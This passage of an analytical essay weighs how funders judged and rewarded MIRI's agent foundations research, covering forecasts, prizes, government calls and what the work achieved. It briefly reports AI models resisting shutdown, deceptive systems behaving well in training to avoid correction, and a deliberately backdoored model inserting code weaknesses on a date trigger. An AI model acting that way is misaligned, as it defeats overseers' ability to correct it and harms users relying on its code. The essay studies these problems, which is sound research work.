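people whose errors are unrelated.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Six recommenders are worth | Twelve recommenders are worth |
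|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation is 0.5, even a thousand recommenders are worth less than two independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for people who judge agent foundations, but it is probably well above zero, because these people often read the same forums, know the same researchers and ask each other for advice. At least three of the 2025 recommenders had also taken part in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

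Funders can reduce the problem by asking people for their opinions before they hear each other's. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked several people to estimate the grants' relative value, then suggested a better procedure. Participants would first read a description with as little opinion as possible and make their own estimates. They would then read a more subjective summary and could revise their estimates.

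Open Philanthropy's committee voted after a discussion, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders revise their estimates as they talk. Discussion is useful because one member may know a fact that changes everyone's mind. If funders also published the estimates from before the discussion, donors could see how much the participants agreed before hearing one another.

Choosing people from different circles would help too. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked on LessWrong for suggestions of recommenders and of networks where it might find more. Many LessWrong readers already belong to circles the fund knows.

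### The case for relying on insiders

Funders can reply that only people who have worked with a researcher for years know enough to judge them. These colleagues know whether the researcher admits mistakes, finishes projects and has good ideas in private. They are also likely to be the researcher's friends, but if a funder excludes them, the remaining judges will be independent and have nothing to base a judgment on.

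Open Philanthropy had made a more general case for trust in 2017, in *Projects, People and Processes*. In a people-based approach, a funder makes grants because it trusts the people who recommend them, even if it does not agree with every planned activity. Open Philanthropy warned that if staff must instead defend each project to their superiors, they may choose what is easy to justify over what they think is best. It also acknowledged that the main difficulty with trust is deciding whom to trust and about what, since someone can be an excellent judge in one area and a poor one in another.

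A colleague's good opinion of MIRI's staff is evidence of their ability and honesty, which affect the quality of the work, but much weaker evidence that the work is relevant. Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that an outstanding leader who works on the wrong thing can succeed on their own terms without the grant having been a good one. MIRI largely gave up the new research at the end of 2020, an outcome that its staff's good character could not have ruled out.

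Habryka used other people's judgement more carefully in 2019, when he recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to stop an AI system from having large side effects. Turner described his planned thesis as "Limited Agent Foundations". Habryka admired how Turner taught himself the mathematics, wrote up his ideas early and asked for criticism, but thought the research itself was very unlikely to solve the main problems of alignment. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted disagreed, and said he probably would not have done so without their judgement. Readers could see which part of the decision rested on his own knowledge and which part on theirs.

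Research can be kept from the public and still be shown to some reviewers. This weakens the funders' reply, which is strongest when the only choice is between an insider's opinion and none. Dewey and Christiano had reviewed logical induction in 2016 while it was still confidential. Open Philanthropy did not mention a similar review of the new research when explaining its 2019 and 2020 grants. Such a review would have taken some of the time and freedom that the policy was meant to protect, and the reviewer might have needed months to understand half-formed ideas, but that seems reasonable for a grant of $7.7 million.

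## Milestones, prizes and formal problems as ways to make theory assessable

Funders and theorists can agree in advance on something to check, such as a forecast or the solution to a stated problem, so that funders don't have to either trust the theorists or wait for a practical use. MIRI began by forecasting its own progress.

### MIRI's yearly forecasts

For 2015 to 2017, Soares predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each research area, on the same scale from 1 to 5 that MIRI used for its grades. He and Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, also gave the grades. The table below uses the areas that MIRI had before it merged some of them:

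| Research area | Soares's forecasts for 2015, 2016 and 2017 | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and modelling the world | 3, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Tolerating designers' errors | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Specifying human values | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

Soares was exactly right in 8 of 15 cases. For 2016 and 2017, his errors total 10 points and would have totaled only 7 if he had repeated each area's previous grade, but those ten forecasts are too few to judge his skill. The row for Vingean reflection matters more to a funder, because Soares twice expected very little there and MIRI twice gave itself a 4. A funder who pays only for planned progress will miss some of the best results if researchers cannot predict where those will come from.

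For 2018, Garrabrant forecast a 3 in decision theory and embedded world-models, and a 2 in robust delegation, subsystem alignment and everything else. MIRI reported that three of the five areas fell short of his forecasts, with decision theory getting a 2 and embedded world-models and robust delegation each getting a 1.

These grades covered only published work. MIRI had been disclosing less of its research since early 2017, and in 2018 it kept more private than Garrabrant had expected, so it warned readers not to treat the grades as a measure of its overall progress. The grades also depended on the year in which a result was counted. Sam Eisenstat solved a problem in logical uncertainty in 2017, and MIRI published the solution in 2018. Garrabrant thought it deserved a 2, but he counted it towards 2017, which left embedded world-models with a 1 for 2018.

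MIRI made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose. Donors therefore lost the forecasts just as MIRI was asking them to fund more research they could not read.

Even without the secrecy, a forecast of "modest" progress is hard for an outsider to check. A forecast that MIRI would prove a particular theorem by December would have been much easier to check, but it would also have tied the researchers to a question that might have stopped looking important before then.

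### Prizes for past work and for new ideas

In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. MIRI would put any money beyond that into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety. It wanted to offer $5 million in prizes, about two and a half times its annual budget, but the $500,000 grant left it far short of the funding it needed to start offering them.

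Prizes appeal to funders because they pay only for results, but this shifts the risk to the researcher. Suppose someone needs $20,000 to live on while working on a problem and has a 10 percent chance of solving it. The prize has to be $200,000 for them to break even on average, and they will still probably get nothing. A foundation that practises hits-based giving can bear those odds much better than a mathematician with rent to pay. Prizes therefore work best for problems that people can attempt in their spare time, or for work they have already done.

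The AI Alignment Prize rewarded completed work. Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano started it in late 2017 and paid $15,000 to six winners in the first round. According to MIRI, Garrabrant took first place in that round and second in the next. Vanessa Kosoy, then a MIRI research associate, won the third, and Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared first place with Alex Turner in the fourth.

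These wins show that MIRI's public work compared well with other entries. The 2016 expert review could not show this because it covered only MIRI's papers. But the prize still relied on the judges' opinions, because there was no agreed test of success. Christiano had also worked with MIRI, and few people were writing about alignment at the time.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a more precise contest, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone even though the video looks normal. But if its trainers reward answers that look right to them, it may learn to describe what a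 person watching the video would believe.

Entrants had to propose a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already published. They could win even if ARC later found a new one. ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 smaller awards. That is about $1,400 per proposal, not counting the judges' time. Nobody solved the problem, but ARC learned which ideas people tended to have and found counterexamples to the main ones.

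This is close to the Builder and Breaker method that Demski later recommended for deconfusion. Outsiders can follow the judging because each rejection comes with a reason. They still have to accept that a merely conceivable failure is enough to reject a method, and people who prefer experiments often do not accept this.

Open Philanthropy also funded a contest for ideas on the shutdown problem, which MIRI had helped to state early on. The problem is how to build a capable AI system that will not interfere when people try to turn it off. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records a grant of $75,000 over 18 months.

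### Calls for proposals that list the problems

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has gone furthest in dividing theory into stated problems. It opened a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 and said it had deliberately chosen areas that the field "currently underrates".

 

Several of its problems come from topics that MIRI had studied. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* and UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* include the following:

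| Topic | A problem on the list | What an answer would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that can read each other's code | How much do AI agents need to see of each other's workings for people to encourage cooperation or discourage collusion? | Whether real AI agents resemble the programs in the theory |
| Agents with limited computing power | Would other models of limited rationality change the outcome of a debate between AI systems? | Which model fits a trained neural network |
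| Logical uncertainty | Which mathematical frameworks support sound reasoning by someone who does not know every logical fact? | Whether anyone building AI would use the framework |
| Judging mathematical claims without a full proof | Can anyone prove the "computational no-coincidence conjecture", a formal version of the idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have a reason? | Whether the reasons would help people predict what an AI system will do |

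Some of the problems are precise enough for an outsider to start work on. In prover-estimator debate, a proposed method for supervising advanced AI, one system argues for an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The current proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. UK AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable and asks applicants to prove this or find a counterexample. Either would be a clear result that a complexity theorist could check without having an opinion about AI risk.

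UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: a proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team should be likely to deliver it. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their plans with an adviser from the institute, and a separate panel then assessed them. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. When the project ends, it checks whether they have achieved the agreed outcomes.

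UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 proposals, of which 101 were shortlisted. The institute announced 60 awards on 20 February 2026, when the fund stood at £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute planned a second round for that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

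MIRI's 2018 research would have struggled to meet the institute's criteria, which call for clear objectives, a method, expected outcomes and tangible outputs. Soares described the goal of MIRI's research as becoming less confused. The institute did leave some room for such work by welcoming projects outside its list and including a "moonshots" entry, which has no subproblems but includes a recommended paper by Alex Appel and Kosoy. Moonshots still had to go through the same assessment as other projects.

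The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave theorists one large task instead of a list of problems. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models of the world to check what other AI systems planned to do. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The theory teams must define formal languages in which people, and later AI systems, can describe the world, state safety requirements and write proofs that a computer can check quickly. ARIA expects a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. It funded work in probability, logic and category theory (a general mathematics of structures and how they combine). It also funded Kosoy's learning-theoretic research, which it now lists as closed.

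Even if a team delivers such a definition, the plan it was meant for may have changed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped choosing a team for the programme's machine-learning part. It also widened the mathematical part to cover areas such as software and hardware verification. Nora Ammann has since become programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the theory teams' contracts, funding and objectives have not changed. However, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives the programme a new aim, which is to build a toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. The theory may be just as useful for this aim, but a team would not show that by finishing the theory on time.

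Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals was mostly for experiments. It offered $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki. The theoretical topics included which solutions AI training tends to favour, and how to use a model's internal workings to estimate the chance of rare misbehaviour. Applicants could also propose conceptual work on AI risk or new approaches to aligning superintelligence. They first sent a short expression of interest, and staff chose whom to invite for a full proposal.

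In 2026 Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, made a much larger grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders include researchers from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. Resolution combines theory with experiments and lists agent foundations among its areas of interest. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and its computing needs. The total is about 11 times what Open Philanthropy recommended for MIRI in its four general grants. The conditions on the additional $52 million are easy to check, but they concern the resources Resolution will use rather than its research results.

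### What cheap proofs can and cannot settle

Theorists can now write their proofs in a language such as Lean and have a computer check every step. This would have exposed the gaps a reviewer found in one of MIRI's proofs in 2016, but it would not have resolved the adviser's doubts about whether Fallenstein and Kumar's paper mattered for safety.

A proof checker such as Lean also checks only the statement it is given. In Wentworth's example of the leaky device, Lean could verify a proof that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret one, but this would not show that zero correlation was the wrong test.

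AI systems are also making proofs easier to find. Resolution suggests that AI could help with alignment theory, citing its recent progress in mathematical research, including the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Resolution expects proofs to help separate real progress from false progress when AI systems do much of the research, and values one proof as highly as a thousand experiments.

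That claim is more plausible for a precise question about a debate method than for a question about what an agent is. Resolution itself says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. It also predicts that its theories will be simplified enough that experiments could always add to the confidence a proof provides, and says that automated research may not work in time.

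Easier proofs may not make a grant for a particular theorem more valuable either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises the chance that a funded team proves a theorem from 10 to 80 percent, but also raises the chance that someone else would prove it without the grant from 20 to 90 percent. The chance that the grant makes the difference is 8 percent both before (0.1 × 0.8) and after (0.8 × 0.1). The chance that the theorem matters for safety is also unchanged. If proofs become plentiful, funders will have more reason to pay people who are good at choosing what to prove.

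### Questions that nobody can state yet

Funding only what people can check may, by Goodhart's law, draw researchers away from questions that are not yet clear enough to pose. In 2018 Soares wondered what it means for a system to reason about the real world, and suspected that the question itself was confused. Nobody could have offered a prize for the answer, because nobody knew what a correct answer would look like. A young theorist who needs a salary has good reason to pick a problem from a funder's list instead.

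It would also defeat one purpose of funding outside research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project partly in case current methods stop working as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" would then be especially important. Researchers who all choose from the same list are less likely to do such work.

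The best reply is that working on precise problems can also clarify vague ones. ARC reports that this has happened in its own research. Its theorists developed a guiding idea called the Matching Sampling Principle, which led to many concrete technical problems. Progress on these clarified the philosophical questions, which led to more technical progress.

ARC's experience is a good reason not to treat precise problems as a distraction, though the evidence is ARC's own account. It is weaker support for problem lists written by funders, because ARC's researchers chose their problems and could drop any they were no longer learning from. A researcher who has promised a funder a particular theorem may have to prove it anyway.

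A funder could reserve part of its money for unclear questions and check after a few years whether the researchers had turned any of them into problems that outside researchers could work on. MIRI's research on programs that read each other's code might pass this test, since AISI listed the subject in 2025. MIRI could not claim all the credit, because the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz published on such programs in 2004.

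## Whether the work paid off

In 2020 MIRI said that the largely unpublished research programme it had begun in 2017 had mostly failed. It has praised its published agent foundations work, but in 2024 it parted with the researchers who did that work because its leaders no longer expected significant results in time.

### The unpublished programme

MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, and then from 2017 to 2020 on a set of research directions it later called "engineering-heavy". In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI told donors that it was starting this new work while continuing its agent foundations research.

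Soares hoped that the new work would lead to a practical way of building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project "has, at this point, largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

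He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. The difference matters to a funder because another team might succeed with the same idea if the execution was bad, but the idea is not worth funding again if the theory was wrong. MIRI described the failed ideas only in general terms, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the project, while others left or moved to different experiments.

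This verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI had continued alongside the new programme. The same update named two pieces of theory as MIRI's most interesting public work of 2020. The first, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, treats the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as one of many ways to divide up a situation, whereas older models start with a fixed boundary. The second, infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. Both address Emmy's position as an agent inside the world she is trying to understand.

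### Why MIRI parted with its theorists

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI maintained its agent foundations team but did not try to expand it. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. Most of MIRI's researchers had answered a poll in late 2023, and their median estimate was that someone would build artificial general intelligence in nine years. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

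That June, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become more pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal status. In the announcement, MIRI praised the team for "some stellar work over the years" and did not call its approach mistaken.

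In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), Abram Demski described the same event more bluntly, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The decision process and job applications had taken up much of his research time that year.

Some people disagreed with MIRI's new priorities. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, thought research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. She suggested that its experience in agent foundations could help it produce theoretical frameworks for AI safety standards. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why MIRI would drop research that the pause it wanted in AI development was supposed to make time for.

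Soares and Yudkowsky had a partial answer. They thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. The reader had anticipated this and pointed out that smarter successors would still benefit from earlier work. That seems right, though MIRI could still reasonably spend its own money on the pause first, since without one there may not be time to use the theory.

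### What MIRI's donors now pay for

MIRI (2025) asked donors to support a communications team, which warns the public about superintelligent AI, and a governance team, which works out how countries could halt its development. It mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" only in passing. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, with about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure included most of the governance work, so most of the research money was for work other than agent foundations.

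According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, a little over half of its $6 million target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than any single grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI with his money. The shortfall and the large gifts are little evidence about agent foundations, because MIRI was raising money for different work.

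### What other people concluded

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored ten research areas by how much they would help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He gave agent foundations 3 out of 10, although he had worked at MIRI. Six areas scored higher, including research on interpreting machine-learning systems, which got an 8. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

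Critch also gave agent foundations 8 out of 10 for educational value, the highest score on his list, because he thought it was best at questioning assumptions that might be wrong. He considered it extremely neglected and estimated that MIRI produced about half of the world's progress in it. He said any given contribution might not help, because a better understanding of decisions could also make harmful systems more powerful, but that targeted work on real ethical problems could be "extremely helpful".

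Critch's argument for studying the basics starts with scale. If people carry out an AI operation a million times, and any one of those operations could cause a disaster, each must be about 99.99994 percent safe to give them even a 55 percent chance of avoiding one, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. Testing alone could hardly establish this, because 95 percent confidence in such a low failure rate would require roughly five million tests without a failure, and the tests would also have to resemble real use. Theory could in principle provide the missing assurance, but Critch's low score for helpfulness suggests that he did not expect most theory to do so.

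Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full-time for the first half, and discussed the experience in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept and Kwa, 2023). Neuroscientists had told him that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would revolutionise their field. AI researchers can already measure every artificial neuron, and he argued that this was one reason to expect a lot from experiments. One reader replied that choosing more concrete problems made sense if deconfusion did not seem useful, but felt strongly that people should still invest in early-stage deconfusion.

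Another defender, commenting on MIRI's 2024 strategy, thought the field had given up too early. By their count, perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter compared them to physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Albert Einstein did without it. Conceptual progress can look like nothing until somebody presents the finished idea. The small number of attempts is a good reason not to call the problem hopeless, but it supports funding new approaches more than funding MIRI's.

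In a December 2024 postmortem of the alignment field, John Wentworth argued that most researchers had drifted towards problems where progress was easy. He wanted the field to recruit people with the technical skill to work on the harder problems. On his account, popularity and a steady output of papers are poor evidence that a research area matters, so the small size of agent foundations does not count against it.

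A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, offered the most favourable verdict. The employee called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of the team's ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also called a "research push of 2020/2021" "absolutely the right bet", but said it had produced "(essentially) nothing". It is unclear whether this push was the programme from 2017 or a later one.

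The employee was answering a reader who asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what each had cost. The employee named projects but gave no costs, and said that MIRI's internal estimates of its chances seemed "pretty calibrated". The estimates would be valuable evidence if donors could see them, because a group that gave its failed projects a 10 percent chance of success deserves more trust than one that gave them 80 percent.

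### Corrigibility

In a 2015 paper, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong formally stated the problem of getting an AI system to accept correction. For example, a robot that expects to get 100 points if it keeps working and none if someone presses its off switch has a reason to stop anyone from reaching the switch.

Armstrong's idea was to give the robot 100 points when someone presses the switch, so that it has no reason to prefer either outcome. A larger reward would give it a reason to get the switch pressed, and a smaller one a reason to protect itself. But even with the right reward, the robot has no reason to keep the switch working. If it loses one point by repairing a loose wire, it gets 100 points for leaving the wire alone and only 99 for repairing it. The four researchers found no proposal that met all their requirements.

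Others have taken up both the term "corrigibility" and the problem it names. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI studied a robot that is unsure what a person wants, and so has a reason to let that person switch it off. Anthropic uses the term in its published account of how its Claude models should behave. The problem would probably have attracted attention even without MIRI's work. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal would try to protect itself. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported tests in which language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism. MIRI helped give researchers a precise version of the problem about ten years before those tests.

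This is harder to credit to HRAD. MIRI's 2014 agenda put corrigibility under tolerance of designers' mistakes, not among the four HRAD topics, and Dewey even counted outside interest in the subject as evidence against HRAD. The paper's method of looking for a goal with exactly stated properties is typical of agent foundations. But someone who funded MIRI for its work on logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection cannot fairly count corrigibility as the result.

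### The taxonomy of Goodhart's law

Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds in 2017, and developed the idea with David Manheim the following year:

- In the regressional kind, a measure is partly noise, so whoever picks the highest score also picks the luckiest errors. The optimizer's curse is an example.
- In the extremal kind, a measure works in ordinary cases and fails in extreme ones. More food is better for a hungry person, but not at 10,000 calories a day.
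- In the causal kind, the measure and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. Children who read well often live in homes full of books, yet a delivery of books may not teach anyone to read.
- In the adversarial kind, someone with different aims exploits the measure.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used these categories to discuss their experiments on language models. When they optimised the models' answers against an imperfect measure of quality, scores on a better measure first rose and then fell. People outside MIRI had thus used the categories directly, on the kind of system that AI companies build.

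Kwa has since worked on a similar problem. His page at the research group FAR.AI, *Thomas Kwa*, lists a paper on a common safeguard that penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The safeguard works if very large errors in the reward are rare enough, but may fail otherwise. The similarity alone does not show that the paper grew out of Garrabrant's taxonomy.

The taxonomy used no difficult mathematics, and others had already described most of its parts. Statisticians knew about selecting on noise, and economists knew that people exploit targets. Someone else would probably have made a similar list within a few years. Garrabrant's version was still useful, and it must have cost very little.

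### "Risks from Learned Optimization"

The 2019 paper on learned optimization by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others is more likely to have changed what AI safety researchers study. It separates two ways training can go wrong. The designers may reward the wrong thing, a failure of outer alignment, or they may reward the right thing and still get a system with a different goal, a failure of inner alignment. The paper also describes a deceptive system, which has a different goal but behaves well in training so that its trainers will not change it.

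Hubinger later used the distinction in his work. In 2020, as MIRI reported, he compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI by how well each handled outer and inner alignment. In 2024 he and others at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained a language model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment tests what happens once a model is deceptive, but not how likely ordinary training is to make a model deceptive.

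*Risks from Learned Optimization* draws partly on agent foundations, since Garrabrant was a coauthor and the problem it describes appears in *Embedded Agency* as subsystem alignment. It also draws heavily on machine learning, which was closer to Hubinger's interests. It does not use the theorems about logical uncertainty.

Researchers would probably have discovered some of it by experiment. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right, a failure they could notice without any theory. But a deceptive system looks fine for as long as it is being tested, so experimenters are less likely to come across one by accident. Paul Christiano was already writing about similar dangers, however, so even this part might have appeared without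 MIRI. Of the four candidates, this seems the most valuable one with a real connection to agent foundations.

### Functional decision theory

Soares and Yudkowsky's functional decision theory is the candidate that comes most directly from HRAD. It tells an agent to ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that other people may have predicted that output. Suppose a driver who reads faces very well finds someone stranded in a desert, and will give them a lift only if they are going to pay $1,000 on reaching town. The older theories recommend keeping the money once in town, because the rescue has already happened. The driver can foresee this and leaves behind anyone who follows those theories. Someone who follows functional decision theory would pay, so they get the lift.

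Critics say functional decision theory gives absurd advice elsewhere. The philosopher William MacAskill invented a case in which an agent must choose between a free box and one that costs $100. A predictor that is almost never wrong has put a bomb in the free box if it expected the agent to pay. The predictor tells the agent in a note that the bomb is there. The theory still recommends the free box, because agents who would take it nearly always find it empty. MacAskill thought that an agent who can see the bomb should obviously pay the $100.

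Philosophers have therefore taken the theory seriously enough to criticise it, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published a paper on it by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. But machine-learning researchers were not using the theory, as Soares had acknowledged.

Parts of the theory might have appeared without MIRI. In the 1980s the philosopher David Gauthier defended keeping agreements for a similar reason, and Wolfgang Spohn later revised causal decision theory to give some of the same answers. Critch listed the groups of two academic computer scientists, Vincent Conitzer and Joe Halpern, alongside MIRI as sources of good work on agents. MIRI probably did more than anyone else to connect these puzzles to AI systems that can predict or copy one another. That connection may become useful, but so far the benefit has been mainly to philosophy.

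### What the research cost

Nobody outside MIRI can say exactly how much it spent on agent foundations. Its total spending roughly doubled between 2015 and 2018, to $3.5 million a year. For 2019 to 2024, MIRI gives only a range, from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. The yearly figures allow a rough total:

| Years | MIRI's main focus | Spending on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Agent foundations | About $3.7 million |
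| 2017–2020 | The largely unpublished programme | $18.7 million to $21 million |
| 2021–2023 | Looking for a new plan, then policy and communications | $16.2 million to $20.8 million |

The total is about $39 million to $45 million over nine years, including offices, fundraising, training and the programme that failed. If agent foundations took all the spending in 2015 and 2016 and a quarter of it afterwards, which is only a guess, it cost $12 million to $14 million. Coefficient Giving spent more than ten times as much on technical AI safety in 2025 alone. By that standard, the payoffs do not have to be very large to justify the cost.

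MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million in total support from Open Philanthropy, by far the most of any contributor on the list. Of the $14.6 million in general support, all but $500,000 came after MIRI began shifting its main effort to the new programme. Logical induction had helped win the larger grants, so a good record in one kind of research helped pay for another kind, which did not succeed.

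### Why the verdict is still in dispute

MIRI stopped the work because it thought time was short, which is little evidence about whether the theory was sound. Two people could both be certain that a theory of agents will succeed and will take 20 years, and disagree only about when AGI will arrive. The one who expects it in nine years would give up, while the one who expects it in 40 would carry on. But timing and soundness are partly connected, because slow progress is also some evidence that an approach is wrong or too difficult.

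The failure of the 2017 programme does not show that funding it was a mistake. Suppose a donor thought its chance of success was equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent. Failure was likely either way, so it should lower the donor's confidence in the 10 percent estimate only from 50 to 48 percent. To learn much more, the donor would have to see the research and find out why it failed. It is therefore as hard to confirm that the programme was the right bet as to confirm that it was a waste.

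There is also no version of the AI safety field that developed without MIRI, so the nearest comparison is with the research that critics preferred at the time. In 2017 Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, an idea related to the approach that Dewey favoured. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT, so judged by practical use, it did far better than HRAD.

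MIRI rejects that test. Its 2024 strategy update said most of the field was working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties". Training on human judgements may stop working once AI systems understand their actions much better than the people judging them. It also made chatbots more useful, which may have sped up the race to build more powerful ones. The method's success will not impress people who fear these outcomes, though those who expect it to keep working have little reason to miss the theory.

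Some of the theorists who worked at MIRI are still trying to complete the research they started. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported one of them, Sam Eisenstat, in 2025, which shows that at least one group of funders still thought the work was worth funding after MIRI decided to stop.
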